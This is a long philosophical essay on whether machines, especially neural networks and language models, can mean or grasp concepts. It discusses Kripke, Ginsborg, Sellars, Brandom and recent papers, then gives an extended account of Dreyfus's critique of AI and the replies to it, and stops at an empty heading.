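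No physical device gives the product of every pair of numbers. A device with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit, since it only has to remember whether to carry, but it cannot multiply numbers of any length. An abstract program with unlimited memory could, but the physical machines that run such programs sometimes make errors and eventually break down. Burgess therefore imagines "nultiplication", a function that gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous $N$ and zero otherwise. If $N$ is larger than any number that anybody will ever multiply, no calculation anybody performs will distinguish nultiplication from multiplication.

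Kripke rejects the natural answer that the machine would give the product if it did not malfunction. Burgess thinks his reason is the most important step in the argument. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics doesn't describe what things are supposed to do. A machine that returns zero for two gigantic numbers malfunctions if it is meant to multiply but works perfectly if it is meant to nultiply. We settle which a calculator is meant to do by asking what its designers intended. If an identical object had fallen from the sky, it would have no designers, and the question would have no answer. Kripke thinks a brain is like the object from the sky, so the program a person's brain runs can't explain what she means.

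Edward Stabler (1987) disagrees in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, arguing that the usual explanation of how a physical device computes a function withstands Kripke's criticisms and need not be circular. Purposes also may not need a designer. The philosopher Ruth Millikan has argued that natural selection supplies them, so that a heart that doesn't pump is defective because hearts were selected for pumping. Burgess rejects this sort of view. On his reading of Darwin, we can say that hearts move blood around the body, but not that this is what they are for.

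A trained neural network falls between the calculator and the object from the sky. Its developers wanted it to add, so they can call a wrong sum a failure. But unlike a calculator's designers, they did not write the procedure it uses. Millikan's approach doesn't help much here either. Training does resemble selection, because it keeps changes to the weights that reduce the error on the training examples. But if all those examples use numbers below 57, a network that computed quus would have the same error as one that added, so the training history would not determine which function the network was selected to compute. Researchers who look inside the network may discover which procedure it uses for larger numbers. If it turned out to be quus, they would call the network defective because they had intended to build something that adds.

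### Agreement with other people

Kripke does not accept that nobody means anything. He thinks Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact that constitutes meaning and asks instead when we are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus". We are entitled to if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. If we consider her alone, she has only her own confidence to go on, like the man with the diary, but when she is among others, they can reject her answers. Kripke's claim is about when people may credit one another with a concept, not that 125 is correct because most people say so.

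As stated, this condition does not exclude machines. A language model that agrees with us about most uses of "plus" and "green" meets it for those words, and a pocket calculator meets it for "plus". Someone who thinks a calculator means nothing by its plus sign must require more than agreement. They might require that a speaker care in some way whether its answers agree with ours, or at least regard its answers as the ones it should give.

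### The child who sorts by colour

Ginsborg proposes an attitude of this kind. She questions Kripke's assumption that you can be confident you ought to say 125 only if you are confident that you meant addition. Her example is a child who has learned to count by twos the way children learn to count by ones, by listening to other people and joining in. The child reaches 40 and says 42. Asked whether she shouldn't have said 43, she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. She may be unable to say what 40 plus 2 is, or what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. She takes 42 to fit what she has said so far, but not because she recognises a rule that it follows. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity. She thinks adults rely on it too, because if a child who had counted to 40 by twos asked us what came next, we would say 42 without first asking which rule she had in mind.

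Colour words work in the same way. A small child who has not yet mastered "green" copies an adult putting green things in a box. She puts the green spoon in and leaves the blue one out, with a sense that the green spoon belongs there. She can't be relying on the rule that green things go in this box, because she would need the concept green to understand it. If she needed the rule first, she could not acquire the concept by sorting. But if her sorting were only a reliable habit, it would be hard to see how it could amount to grasping what the green things have in common. Ginsborg suggests that the child comes to see the green things as belonging together, which the habit alone would not include.

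Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot that has learned to say "green" from a set of objects that were all green, opaque and inedible. The parrot then says "green" of a translucent green cup and a green apple. The training can't explain this, since the objects had all three features in common. The parrot's nature explains it, and the child's nature explains the child's responses in the same way. On Ginsborg's account, the child says 42 because of her training and her nature, and she takes 42 to be fitting because it is what she is inclined to say. The sense of fitness therefore doesn't explain which answer she gives. In a network, the design and training method take the place of the parrot's nature, and they may lead the network to rely on a feature that no child would pick, as when BERT relied on the word "not".

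Ginsborg holds that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum and, each time, to take that answer as appropriate given how one has used "plus" before. This gives her an answer to Kripke's last objection. If you forget to carry and say 115, you have failed to say what you were disposed to regard as appropriate, and she thinks this is enough to make it a mistake. Salt can't make a mistake about dissolving because it doesn't regard dissolving as appropriate or inappropriate. You also don't need to have thought of every sum in advance, since you only have to be disposed to find each answer appropriate when it comes up.

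Ginsborg explains taking an answer to be correct in terms of taking it to be appropriate, so her account would be circular if the two attitudes were the same. She therefore treats taking an answer to be appropriate as the weaker attitude. A child who takes 42 to be appropriate need not think that another child who says 43 has made a mistake, because the other child may be saying numbers at random. The sceptic also cannot ask whether the first child really meant "quappropriate", because that child is not applying a rule that tells her to do what is appropriate.

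But some child might find 43 just as fitting. Ginsborg answers that 42 really is the appropriate number and 43 is not, and that we are entitled to say so even though no neutral principle would convince the other child. She treats a stranger case the same way, in which a child asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 30, 32, 126, 128. The full sequence consists of the numbers on either side of the Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 31 and 127. Ginsborg grants that the child may be a genius, but thinks she still owes us an explanation that a child who said 10 would not owe. I think this is right about how we treat children. I am less comfortable applying it to machines, because patterns of this sort might come quite naturally to a machine and we could easily mistake them for noise.

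Claudine Verheggen objects, in *Towards a New Kind of Semantic Normativity* (2015), that Ginsborg doesn't explain how words come to have conditions of correct application. One possible reply, found in Ginsborg's paper, is that those conditions come from what the speaker is disposed to find appropriate. That works for a slip such as 115, which the speaker would take back if she checked, but less well for someone who always forgets to carry and is always satisfied with the result. He seems to satisfy Ginsborg's conditions for meaning some function other than addition, and then Kripke's objection about mistakes returns. Ginsborg assumes in her paper that a theory of dispositions can deal with such mistakes, and defends the assumption elsewhere. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* objects instead that we have no reason to prefer Ginsborg's view to McDowell's or Barry Stroud's,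 on which meaning has no explanation in other terms. Ginsborg does accept one attitude that she can't explain in other terms, but her view connects what people mean with how they actually respond, which she thinks those views fail to do.

If she is right, correct answers are poor evidence that a machine grasps addition, since the parrot and the child could give the same ones. Our evidence that the child grasps it is that the child is puzzled by 43 and stands by 42. A language model can also reject 43 and defend 42, but it learned from text by people who did so, and it might defend a wrong answer in the same words. Experiments on self-correction can at least show whether the model's objections depend on which answer is wrong.

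### Trainers and learners

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, approached the same problem through teaching. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he asks how anyone could learn a language by learning to obey its rules. The rules are sentences, so the learner would have to understand the language they are in, and would need further rules for that. Sellars thought behaviour could fit a rule without obeying it and without fitting it by accident. A bee's dance, for example, shows other bees where to find nectar. The bee has no conception of the dance as a whole, but each wiggle has its place in the dance because bees whose wiggles formed this pattern survived. Sellars calls this pattern-governed behaviour. A language learner's early speech is like it, except that teachers, rather than natural selection, instil the pattern.

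He later explained the teachers' part by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Some rules tell people what to do. Others only describe how things ought to be, such as the rule that a clock ought to chime on the quarter hour. The clock can't obey this rule, but people who understand it can repair the clock. Similarly, a child ought to respond to red things in good light with "red". At first she can't obey this rule either, but her parents know how she ought to respond, and they encourage and correct her until she does.

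Developers who train a language model on human feedback do something similar. The model produces two answers to a question, a person picks the better one, and the developers use many such choices to adjust the weights so that answers of the preferred kind become more likely. The people who choose have the parents' role. They know, or are supposed to know, what a good answer is, and the training doesn't depend on the model already having that knowledge. The trained model gives good answers partly because people judged answers of that kind to be good, so its good behaviour, like the child's, doesn't match the norm merely by accident. Training on labelled photographs also works this way, because the labels came from someone who knew what strawberries were.

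The parallel is weaker for the earlier stage of training on text prediction, where the right answer is whatever the writer wrote next. If a careless pupil wrote that 68 + 57 is 115, the model should predict 115. Most writers were trying to get things right, so the text as a whole reflects many of their norms, but nobody marks which passages are mistaken.

In Sellars's account, learners later become teachers. The girl whose parents once had to correct her tells her little brother that the ball is not red, and later she corrects herself. She now knows what her parents knew, and can act because she knows it. The account needs this stage because somebody has to be able to teach. Developers put language models in the teacher's place when they use them to judge the answers of other models. These judgements may be only more pattern-governed behaviour, produced by an earlier round of training. But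 the girl's first corrections of her brother were presumably imitations of her parents too, and Sellars's account does not require a sharp moment at which they stopped being so.

### What follows from calling something red

Robert Brandom, who develops Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when, and only when, it sees something red. Brandom denies that the parrot has the concept red. Iron also responds differently to different surroundings, rusting in some and not in others, but we don't think it has the concept of damp. Unlike the parrot, a person who calls something red knows that anything red is coloured and not green all over, and that anything scarlet is red. On Brandom's view, understanding the word consists in a practical mastery of such inferences.

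Brandom describes this mastery in terms of what speakers are committed and entitled to. If you say that the flower on the table is red, you commit yourself to its being red, and therefore to its being coloured. Other people may ask what entitles you to say so, and you can reply that you have just seen it. If somebody then points out that the lamp in that room is red, you may lose your entitlement until you have looked again in daylight. If you were confused, you might commit yourself both to the flower's being red and to its being green all over, but you couldn't be entitled to both claims. Each speaker keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

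The classifier that returned "class 949" resembles the parrot, since it puts strawberries in their class and draws no conclusions about them. A language model trained only on text has the opposite strengths. It can tell you that scarlet things are red and that a red light might mislead you, but it has never responded to anything red. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* explains that Sellars distinguishes moves within a language from two kinds of transition between language and the world. Some transitions enter the language, such as saying "red" at the sight of a tomato, and others leave it, such as fetching the tomato when asked. A text-only model makes only the moves within language. Many newer systems also take in pictures, and some control machines, so they do something like all three. If the parrot's only fault were that it cannot draw inferences, it would be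 hard to find the same fault in these systems. But Brandom also requires commitment, which is a standing among other speakers and not simply a skill.

Brandom discusses artificial intelligence directly in a chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He takes its central claim to be that the ability to use a language can be built up from abilities that do not require one, just as someone who can multiply and subtract can do long division by combining those abilities in the right order. This claim need not be about computers or symbols. Brandom doubts it because of how speakers change their minds. When someone learns that her fridge is on, she revises a few beliefs and leaves the rest alone. Yet she can form very odd concepts, such as Jerry Fodor's concept of a fridgeon, which is any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When Fodor switches his fridge on, every particle in the universe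 becomes a fridgeon, and a sensible person ignores this change. A creature without language cannot form such concepts, so it has never had to ignore such changes. Brandom finds it implausible that one could assemble the speaker's ability to tell which changes matter from abilities that such a creature has. He offers this as a reason for doubt rather than a proof.

Children acquire the ability anyway. Brandom contrasts assembling an ability step by step with training, in which teacher and learner respond to each other, and which may succeed even when nobody could write down the steps. Language models partly fit both descriptions. Developers train them, but the result is a sequence of multiplications and additions, none of which requires a language. If such a model can revise its claims as sensibly as a person does when it receives new information, then what Brandom thought implausible has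 happened. If irrelevant details easily mislead it, his doubt has some support, though such details sometimes mislead people too.

### Whether language models take part in the practice

Reto Gubelmann thinks that norms of use are all that meaning requires. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), he responds to the symbol grounding problem, the argument that a model's words are meaningless because nothing connects them to the things they stand for. He argues that this problem arises only if we assume that words get their meaning by standing for things, or that a model thinks in an inner language whose symbols need meanings of their own. If the meaning of a word lies in the norms for using it, the problem does not arise. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, he proposes that whether something understands language depends on how well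 it adapts, by itself, to many different linguistic tasks in many settings. The paper that quotes him adds that we should look for meaning in conversations between people and models, where either party can make mistakes and the conversation can correct them, instead of in the model's inner layers.

This disposes of one argument against models, but a critic who accepts that meaning lies in norms can still ask whose norms they are. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that whatever competence models seem to have derives from human experience and human practices. Their definition of error shows what they have in mind. Let $h$ be a person's situation when she asks a question, $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ the set of claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ the set of claims in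 the model's answer. The answer is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

and anything in it that falls outside the human set is a hallucination. The standard is entirely human. But a teacher who marks a child's sums also compares them with what a competent adult would write, and this doesn't show that the child can't add. To conclude that the model has no grasp of its own, one needs a difference between the model and the child that the definition doesn't mention.

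Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that, in Brandom's terms, only the human keeps score in a conversation with a language model. She decides whether an answer is correct and bears the consequences if she relies on it, and an answer that nobody reads has no standing. On his view, we can call the model's answer wrong, but the model has not made a mistake, because it has not undertaken a commitment. He says better models won't change this. Standing is a position in a practice where participants challenge and sanction one another, so no test of a system's behaviour could show that it has any. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

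Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a related conclusion from the ethics of conversation. Passengers can learn equally well from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it, and some philosophers infer that the computer has asserted something. Almotahari thinks that in the central cases of assertion one person gives another her word, and that this requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the listener's purposes properly into account and speak accordingly. In a shared undertaking, this respect calls for respect in return, since someone who benefits from it and gives nothing back is taking advantage. But he argues that we don't owe language models this respect, so they don't have it for us and can't make assertions. He thinks this also raises a doubt about whether they know what words mean, though he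 doesn't claim to have settled that.

A liar doesn't respect his listener's purposes, but he has to know what his words mean to deceive her. Almotahari answers that uncooperative speech is possible only where people usually cooperate. That seems true of a whole language, but an individual speaker could still understand words without cooperating, and a language model might be such a speaker. Someone impressed by how closely a model adapts its answers to what users want could also reverse Almotahari's argument, concluding that the model does have discursive respect and that we therefore owe it something. I find that conclusion hard to believe, but it shows how much his argument depends on our already being sure that we owe models nothing.

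People's assessment of what a model produces is not enough to give it a place in the practice. People also assess thermometers, and call one wrong if it reads three degrees too high, but nobody thinks that a thermometer has a concept of temperature. Adjusting the thermometer until it reads correctly doesn't give it that concept. Training also adjusts a network in response to correction, and a thing can change in this way without treating anything as a mistake. So Fenoglio is right that a system does not hold itself to a standard just because we hold its output to one.

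Fenoglio's own conditions, however, are too strict a test of who grasps a concept. A four-year-old has little standing of the sort he describes. Nobody would rely on her word in a serious matter, and her parents answer for the damage she does. Yet she knows what red is, and she will correct her brother when he gets the color of the ball wrong. Grasping red doesn't require being answerable for the consequences of what one says, although such answerability is important for deciding whom to blame when a model gives bad advice, and Fenoglio's account is strong on that question.

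The claim that capability makes no difference faces a further difficulty. If standing depends only on how people treat something, people could give it to a model by treating the model differently, and its present lack of standing is a fact about our customs. If standing depends on what something can do, such as noticing that two claims conflict and withdrawing one, better models might come to have it, and tests are relevant. Brandom's scorekeeping seems to require both, since others must hold the speaker to her claims and she must be able to hold them to theirs. A language model that points out a contradiction in a user's argument is, at least outwardly, holding the user to their claims. Fenoglio would say that it only produces text that people take as criticism. But we could describe the girl's first correction of her brother in much the same way, and we come to see it as more than that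 when she also accepts correction from him and starts to catch her own mistakes.

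## Dreyfus on symbolic programs and neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who died in 2017, thought that people can pick out what matters in a situation because they have similar bodies, similar needs and a shared way of life. The girl who tells her little brother that the ball is not red, for example, can ignore that it is also wet, half flat or owned by the neighbours, without being given a list of things to ignore. From 1965 onwards, Dreyfus argued that symbolic programs could not pick out what matters. He later argued, for a different reason, that neural networks were unlikely to do so either.

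### Rules and separate facts

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) traces symbolic AI back to a question Socrates asked Euthyphro, who was about to prosecute his own father for murder in the name of piety. Socrates asked what makes every pious action pious, so that he could use the answer as a standard for judging other actions. Plato went on to demand such a standard for all knowledge, and he denied that a cook who goes by taste has any. Leibniz, by contrast, thought that a craftsman's skill was also a theory, but a complicated one that nobody had written down yet. He hoped to assign numbers to concepts so that people could settle arguments by calculating.

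In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the RAND Corporation, realised that a computer's strings of ones and zeros could stand for things in the world as well as for numbers, and that a program could contain rules relating these symbols. Dreyfus objected to two assumptions behind the research that followed. One is that people could, at least in principle, write down everything they know as rules. The other is that the world consists of facts that make sense separately from one another, so that a programmer could enter them one at a time. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an intelligent artificial agent with a body, given parts sufficiently like ours.

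Some early programs avoided the difficulty by keeping their subject small. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from about 1970, obeyed typed English commands to move simulated blocks. Researchers hoped to make such miniature worlds gradually more realistic and then join them together. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering, explained why they thought this would fail. They pointed out that the worlds of business and theatre make sense only against a background of concerns that people also have outside them. A set of facts about blocks has no such background, so adding more sets of the same kind would not produce one.

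### The regress of rules

Rules also have to fit the occasions on which people use them. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) borrows an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who describes a society in which someone who immediately hands back an identical object has in effect refused the gift. The rule that one should return a gift therefore needs a second rule, which says that the return gift must come later and be different. How much later, and how different, depends on the occasion. A third rule could distinguish the occasions, but somebody would then have to recognise which occasion this was. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever finish applying the first one.

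Wittgenstein's signpost illustrates the same regress, and Dreyfus finds that both sides of the dispute about AI acknowledge it. Aristotle wrote that no formula determines how far a man may go wrong before he is to blame, because this depends on the particular case, which one has to perceive. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, admitted that critics could object to his definition of a procedure because it left some person or agent to interpret the rules.

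A running computer does not get stuck in this regress. Its circuits carry out each instruction without interpreting it, and the programmer ends the regress by tying the last rule to a feature the machine can detect. But the machine then applies that rule whether or not it suits the occasion. This does no harm in chess, where everything that determines whether a move is legal is on the board or in the record of the game. With gifts, the programmer would have to anticipate everything that might matter about an occasion. Rules can therefore produce behaviour, but the regress shows that something other than a rule has to determine whether a rule is suitable. In a symbolic program, the programmer makes that judgment in advance.

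### Finding what is relevant

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was the most ambitious attempt to do without this judgment. Lenat's team set out to write down the millions of things that people take for granted when they read an encyclopedia, including that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Dreyfus asked how the program would find the right fact. It would have to categorise the present situation, search its store for facts that might be relevant to situations of that type, and work out which of them were. Each added fact lengthens the search. People seem to be different, because the more we know about a friend, the more easily we remember what is relevant to a question about her. Lenat proposed adding knowledge about how to use the knowledge, but Dreyfus replied that this would only give the program more facts to search.

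One of Lenat's examples is "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to mean the dog, but they would take it to mean the window if the second sentence were "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it". Dreyfus thought that readers work out what "it" means by imagining how they would feel in front of a pet shop and drawing on their bodily familiarity with getting close to something behind glass, rather than by looking up facts about dogs and windows.

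He also tells of a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics. Late in a game, the manager replaces one batter with another, who hits a home run. The team's owner complains anyway, because the computer showed that the replacement had the lower average. The manager answers that the replacement had the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner says that the replacement did worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. More statistics would prolong the argument. The manager needs to know what sort of situation he is in to know which figures matter, but he can only tell what sort it is by noticing the things that matter. Dreyfus calls this the circularity of relevance, and he thinks only experience gets people out of it.

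### Skill without rules

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers describe how experience does this. They distinguish five stages of skill, from novice to expert, and chess is one of their main examples. A beginner follows rules about features he can identify without understanding the game, such as how many pieces each side has. With practice he starts to notice things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a goal and looks at the board in terms of it. A proficient player no longer has to choose a goal, because certain parts of the position stand out as important. Finally, the right move simply occurs to an expert, though she checks it before playing if she has time.

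Edward Feigenbaum, who worked on programs meant to reproduce expert advice, thought that experts still follow the beginner's rules, but unconsciously, as we do when we tie our shoelaces. Dreyfus replied that we might as well say a cyclist who learned with training wheels is still using invisible ones. The comparison shows that people need not keep using the rules they learned a skill with, but it doesn't prove that experts have stopped, since an expert following rules unconsciously would also have the impression of simply seeing what to do.

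Critics at the time said that the Dreyfus brothers had described how expertise feels, whereas symbolic AI explained how it works. Newell and Simon argued that nobody had a specific alternative. The brothers first suggested that the brain might match situations using something like holograms. Dreyfus later admitted that this was unconvincing, because no one had found anything like a hologram in the brain. The revival of neural networks in the 1980s gave the brothers a much better answer, because a network that has learned from examples can respond to a new case without applying rules about it.

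Dreyfus extends his account of skill to concepts, holding that knowing what a gift is cannot be separated from knowing how to give one. He argues that an outsider with a complete description of past gifts would be lost when someone introduced a new kind of gift and everybody else recognised it as exactly right. This is persuasive about recognising new gifts. But an anthropologist who gives gifts clumsily may understand very well what the local people are doing, so a person can recognise gifts without being skilled at giving them. Dreyfus also allows that a stranger might need the sort of facts a database contains.

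### What counts as the same type

Neural networks had already been popular once. Frank Rosenblatt built a learning device called the perceptron in the 1950s, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical analysis of what it could not do. For instance, a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections could not tell whether the number of lit points in its input was odd or even, unless it had an impractically large number of components. The analysis did not show that networks with several layers had the same limits, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that other researchers treated it as if it did.

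The brothers welcomed the return of networks because a network could acquire a skill without anyone supplying a theory of it. One of their examples is NETtalk, which learned to pronounce printed English. Its trainers gave it several pages of text and, for each string of seven characters, the correct pronunciation of the middle letter. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training, English speakers could easily understand it. Dreyfus reports that when researchers examined the units between its input and output, they found no features that appeared consistently when training started from different weights. He took this to support his view that coping with something does not require a theory of it.

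Dreyfus's objection to networks concerns new cases. Many functions fit any set of training examples but differ elsewhere, as addition and quus do. A trained network computes one of these functions, so it will always generalise to new inputs in some way. Its designers expect it to treat new inputs of the same type in the same way, and if it doesn't, they say that it has failed to generalise. But Dreyfus and his brother point out that one could equally say that the network had been using a different definition of "type" all along.

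The Dreyfuses, unlike Kripke's sceptic, ask why people usually generalise in the same way. A number sequence in an intelligence test can always be continued in more than one way, yet most people agree on which continuation is reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, add that human experts tend to agree about a new situation even though each learned from different cases. Two networks trained on identical cases could give completely different answers for new ones if they started with different weights.

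A designer can reduce the disagreement by restricting the functions the network can learn, so that only one of them will fit, given enough examples. Dreyfus and Dreyfus grant that this works for toy problems where everyone agrees what a reasonable generalisation would be. But they argue that in ordinary life a large part of intelligence lies in generalising in a way that suits the context. If the designer has decided beforehand which generalisations the network may make, the intelligence is the designer's. They conclude that a network that learned to generalise as people do from its own experience would have to "share our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body that could be hurt.

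Dreyfus uses mirror images to support his claim about the body. He thinks we see a left glove and a right glove as alike because of our bodies. If a system treated mirror images as different but grouped together all objects with some red on them, we would call it unteachable rather than original. This example makes it plausible that our bodies affect some of the similarities we notice, but it does not show that all of them depend on our bodies, or that a system could not learn them in another way.

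### Learning from rewards

By 1992 researchers were also working on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and then receives a numerical reward or penalty. Dreyfus thought this was closer to how people acquire skills. A backgammon program had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without an expert telling it the right moves. But to respond to situations it has not met, such a system must still learn which of their features matter.

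One procedure, by David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling, initially treated every feature as irrelevant and kept statistics on each. If a feature seemed to affect how well an action worked, the procedure treated it as relevant from then on. Dreyfus objected that a feature may matter only in combination with others. Thirty features that are each present or absent give $2^{30}$, or more than a billion, possible situations. A feature may also matter in one situation and not in another, and nobody could list in advance every feature that might matter.

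Defining the rewards was another difficulty. Winning is an obvious reward in backgammon, but nobody has a formula for how appropriate a remark was at a funeral. According to Dreyfus, people don't need one because their needs and emotions give them a direct sense of what is appropriate. Training language models on human feedback avoids part of this problem because the reward comes from people's sense of what is appropriate, though the model itself may have no such sense.

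Dreyfus summed up these difficulties as a dilemma. Programmers of symbolic AI would have to write down everything that people understand simply by being human. Designers of learning machines avoid that task, but they would have to build a machine enough like a human being to learn what human beings learn.

### The network and the tanks

Dreyfus is also one of the main sources of a well-known story about a network that generalised wrongly. In his version, the US Army wanted a network that could find tanks in a forest. Researchers photographed the forest without tanks, and on a later day with tanks partly hidden behind the trees. The trained network correctly sorted these photographs and others held back from training, but it failed on new photographs the researchers took in the same forest. Eventually someone noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those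 without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

Dreyfus tells this story as fact in the 1992 book, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus call it a legend in their article of the same year. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects many versions from 1992 onwards. Sometimes the weather is reversed, sometimes the network has to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones, and in a version that Minsky told, someone had developed two rolls of film differently. None leads back to an original experiment.

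The closest real project the investigation found was at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s, where Laveen Kanal and a colleague designed a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no embarrassing failure. An earlier report on the research describes processing the photographs to remove overall brightness, which would have made it hard for the system to rely on the weather.

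The story may have begun with a remark by the computer scientist Ed Fredkin at a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. In an email quoted in a post called *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin remembered standing up after the talk and saying that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only that difference. If his memory is right, he was suggesting a possible explanation, which other people repeated as a finding over the years.

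BERT's reliance on the word "not" is a documented example of much the same problem, so Dreyfus's argument does not depend on the tank story. The story would in any case be weak support for his conclusion that a network must share our common sense, because someone could fix this network by photographing tanks in all weathers, without giving it a body. Dreyfus could fairly reply that a person first has to realise that the weather is irrelevant, along with countless other things. But a very large and varied collection of photographs separates tanks from many irrelevant features that nobody has thought about, though how far this can go is an empirical question.

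### Replies from the AI researchers and others

AI researchers were hostile at first. Papert began his draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, by accusing Dreyfus of reviving an old game of inventing curious arguments about AI. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books, was more sympathetic but found much of its evidence out of date. He did not think it interesting that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program in 1960, especially as a later program had beaten Dreyfus. In a letter to the editors, Dreyfus accepted that a list of failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible, but he thought optimists still had to show how to program the human context of intelligence or do without it.

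John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, did not think slow progress counted against the symbolic approach. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) says the Dreyfus brothers' history is roughly correct but leaves out his 1958 proposal to give programs common sense. The task had looked difficult to him even then, so he had always thought AI was likely to be a hard scientific problem.

When McCarthy reviewed the 1992 book, he defended the use of logic in AI and pointed to work on reasoning by default. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. People do withdraw conclusions, as when they assume that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. McCarthy's own method for programming this uses rules such as

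$$\text{Bird}(x) \land \lnot \text{Abnormal}(x) \rightarrow \text{Flies}(x),$$

which says that a bird flies unless it is abnormal in the relevant way. The program assumes that as few things are abnormal as its information allows. A rule of this kind can apply without anyone having listed all its exceptions, so the method weakens the charge that rules always need more rules. But someone still has to tell the program that being a penguin makes a bird abnormal in this respect and being called Tweety does not. Dreyfus's question about relevance remains.

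Other critics doubted the importance of the body. In a television documentary, the producers challenged Dreyfus with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings, a body that others could move around in the world, and expert skill in talking to people. This is true, but he thereby concedes that a person can do without much of the bodily skill he had emphasised. Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*, accepts Dreyfus's predictions but finds three faults in Dreyfus's book. As his title suggests, Collins wanted to separate having a body from being part of a society, and Madeleine was part of one.

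### What language models have overtaken

Dreyfus's prediction about symbolic AI has held up well. He thought the attempt to base intelligence on written facts and rules would very likely be over by the end of the twentieth century, and nobody built a program with ordinary common sense that way. Symbolic methods are still useful for other work, such as checking mathematical proofs.

Dreyfus's expectations about networks have not held up. He wrote in 1992 that connectionism was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail", and that nobody had any idea how to make a network generalise as human intelligence requires. Current language models easily resolve the "it" in the sentences about Mary, and they answer questions about articles they have not seen before, which is roughly what Lenat hoped Cyc would do. The Dreyfus brothers were right to be careful about games, since they saw no theoretical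 reason why networks could not master chess.

Dreyfus offered Williams a choice between programming the human context into a machine and showing that a machine could do without it. The developers of language models did neither. The models learned much of that context from people's writing, as Durt observed. Dreyfus's objection to gathering statistics also applies less well to these models. He assumed that a system would have to keep separate figures for every combination of features, but a large network does not, because it uses the same weights for all its responses.

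Part of Dreyfus's argument does not depend on predictions. Examples alone do not settle which generalisation is appropriate, and for concepts such as gift or game, the answer depends heavily on what people need and do. This would be true even if every machine generalised exactly as we do, because the point concerns where the standard comes from. Dreyfus also claimed that only something with a body and needs similar to ours could meet that standard, which might be false even if he was right about its source. Someone born without a sense of smell can learn from other people which smells they find disgusting, though she might do badly with a smell that nobody had ever mentioned. Language models may be in a similar position with many concepts, and measurements of what people and models treat as similar can help show how serious that limitation is.

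### Haugeland and Smith on caring

John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus's, thought machines lacked something more basic than particular bodily skills. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Many stories depend on shame, pride or the fear of looking foolish, and he argued that readers can follow them only if they care what sort of people they themselves are. Haugeland concluded that a system to which nothing matters cannot really read.

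In a later essay, *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), Haugeland explained what caring has to do with getting things right. A bishop in chess that starts on a white square can never reach a black one. If a player finds it on a black square, she looks again, asks whether somebody knocked the board, and goes back over the moves instead of just recording its new position. If nothing explains the bishop's position, she has to admit that the game is no longer chess. Haugeland thought that people who apply concepts to the world must be committed to standards in the same way, refusing to tolerate what the standards exclude and taking responsibility for finding the mistake. Agreement with other people is not enough, since everyone at the table may have overlooked the same illegal move.

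Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, builds on Haugeland in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what present computers do, including neural networks, "reckoning", and reserves "judgment" for careful thought by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting well in it. A program may find tumours in X-rays more reliably than a doctor, but the doctor knows that the X-ray is of a patient and that mixing up the files would be a disaster. Smith thinks a system has judgment only if it treats its own representations as answerable to a world that may differ from them. He does not rule out machines with judgment, but he sees no current approach that leads to them.

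Smith and Haugeland avoid the weakness in Dreyfus's argument from the body, because a system can answer correctly without caring whether it is correct. But their requirement is harder to test. A system could be programmed, or could learn, to check its answers, and a critic could still say that it did not care about the result. Even so, commitment in Haugeland's sense ought to make some difference to what a system does. One would expect a committed system to notice when two of its classifications conflict and to look for the error, even when nobody has complained. A system that never did this would probably lack commitment, whatever one thinks about its feelings.

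### Dreyfus and Wittgenstein

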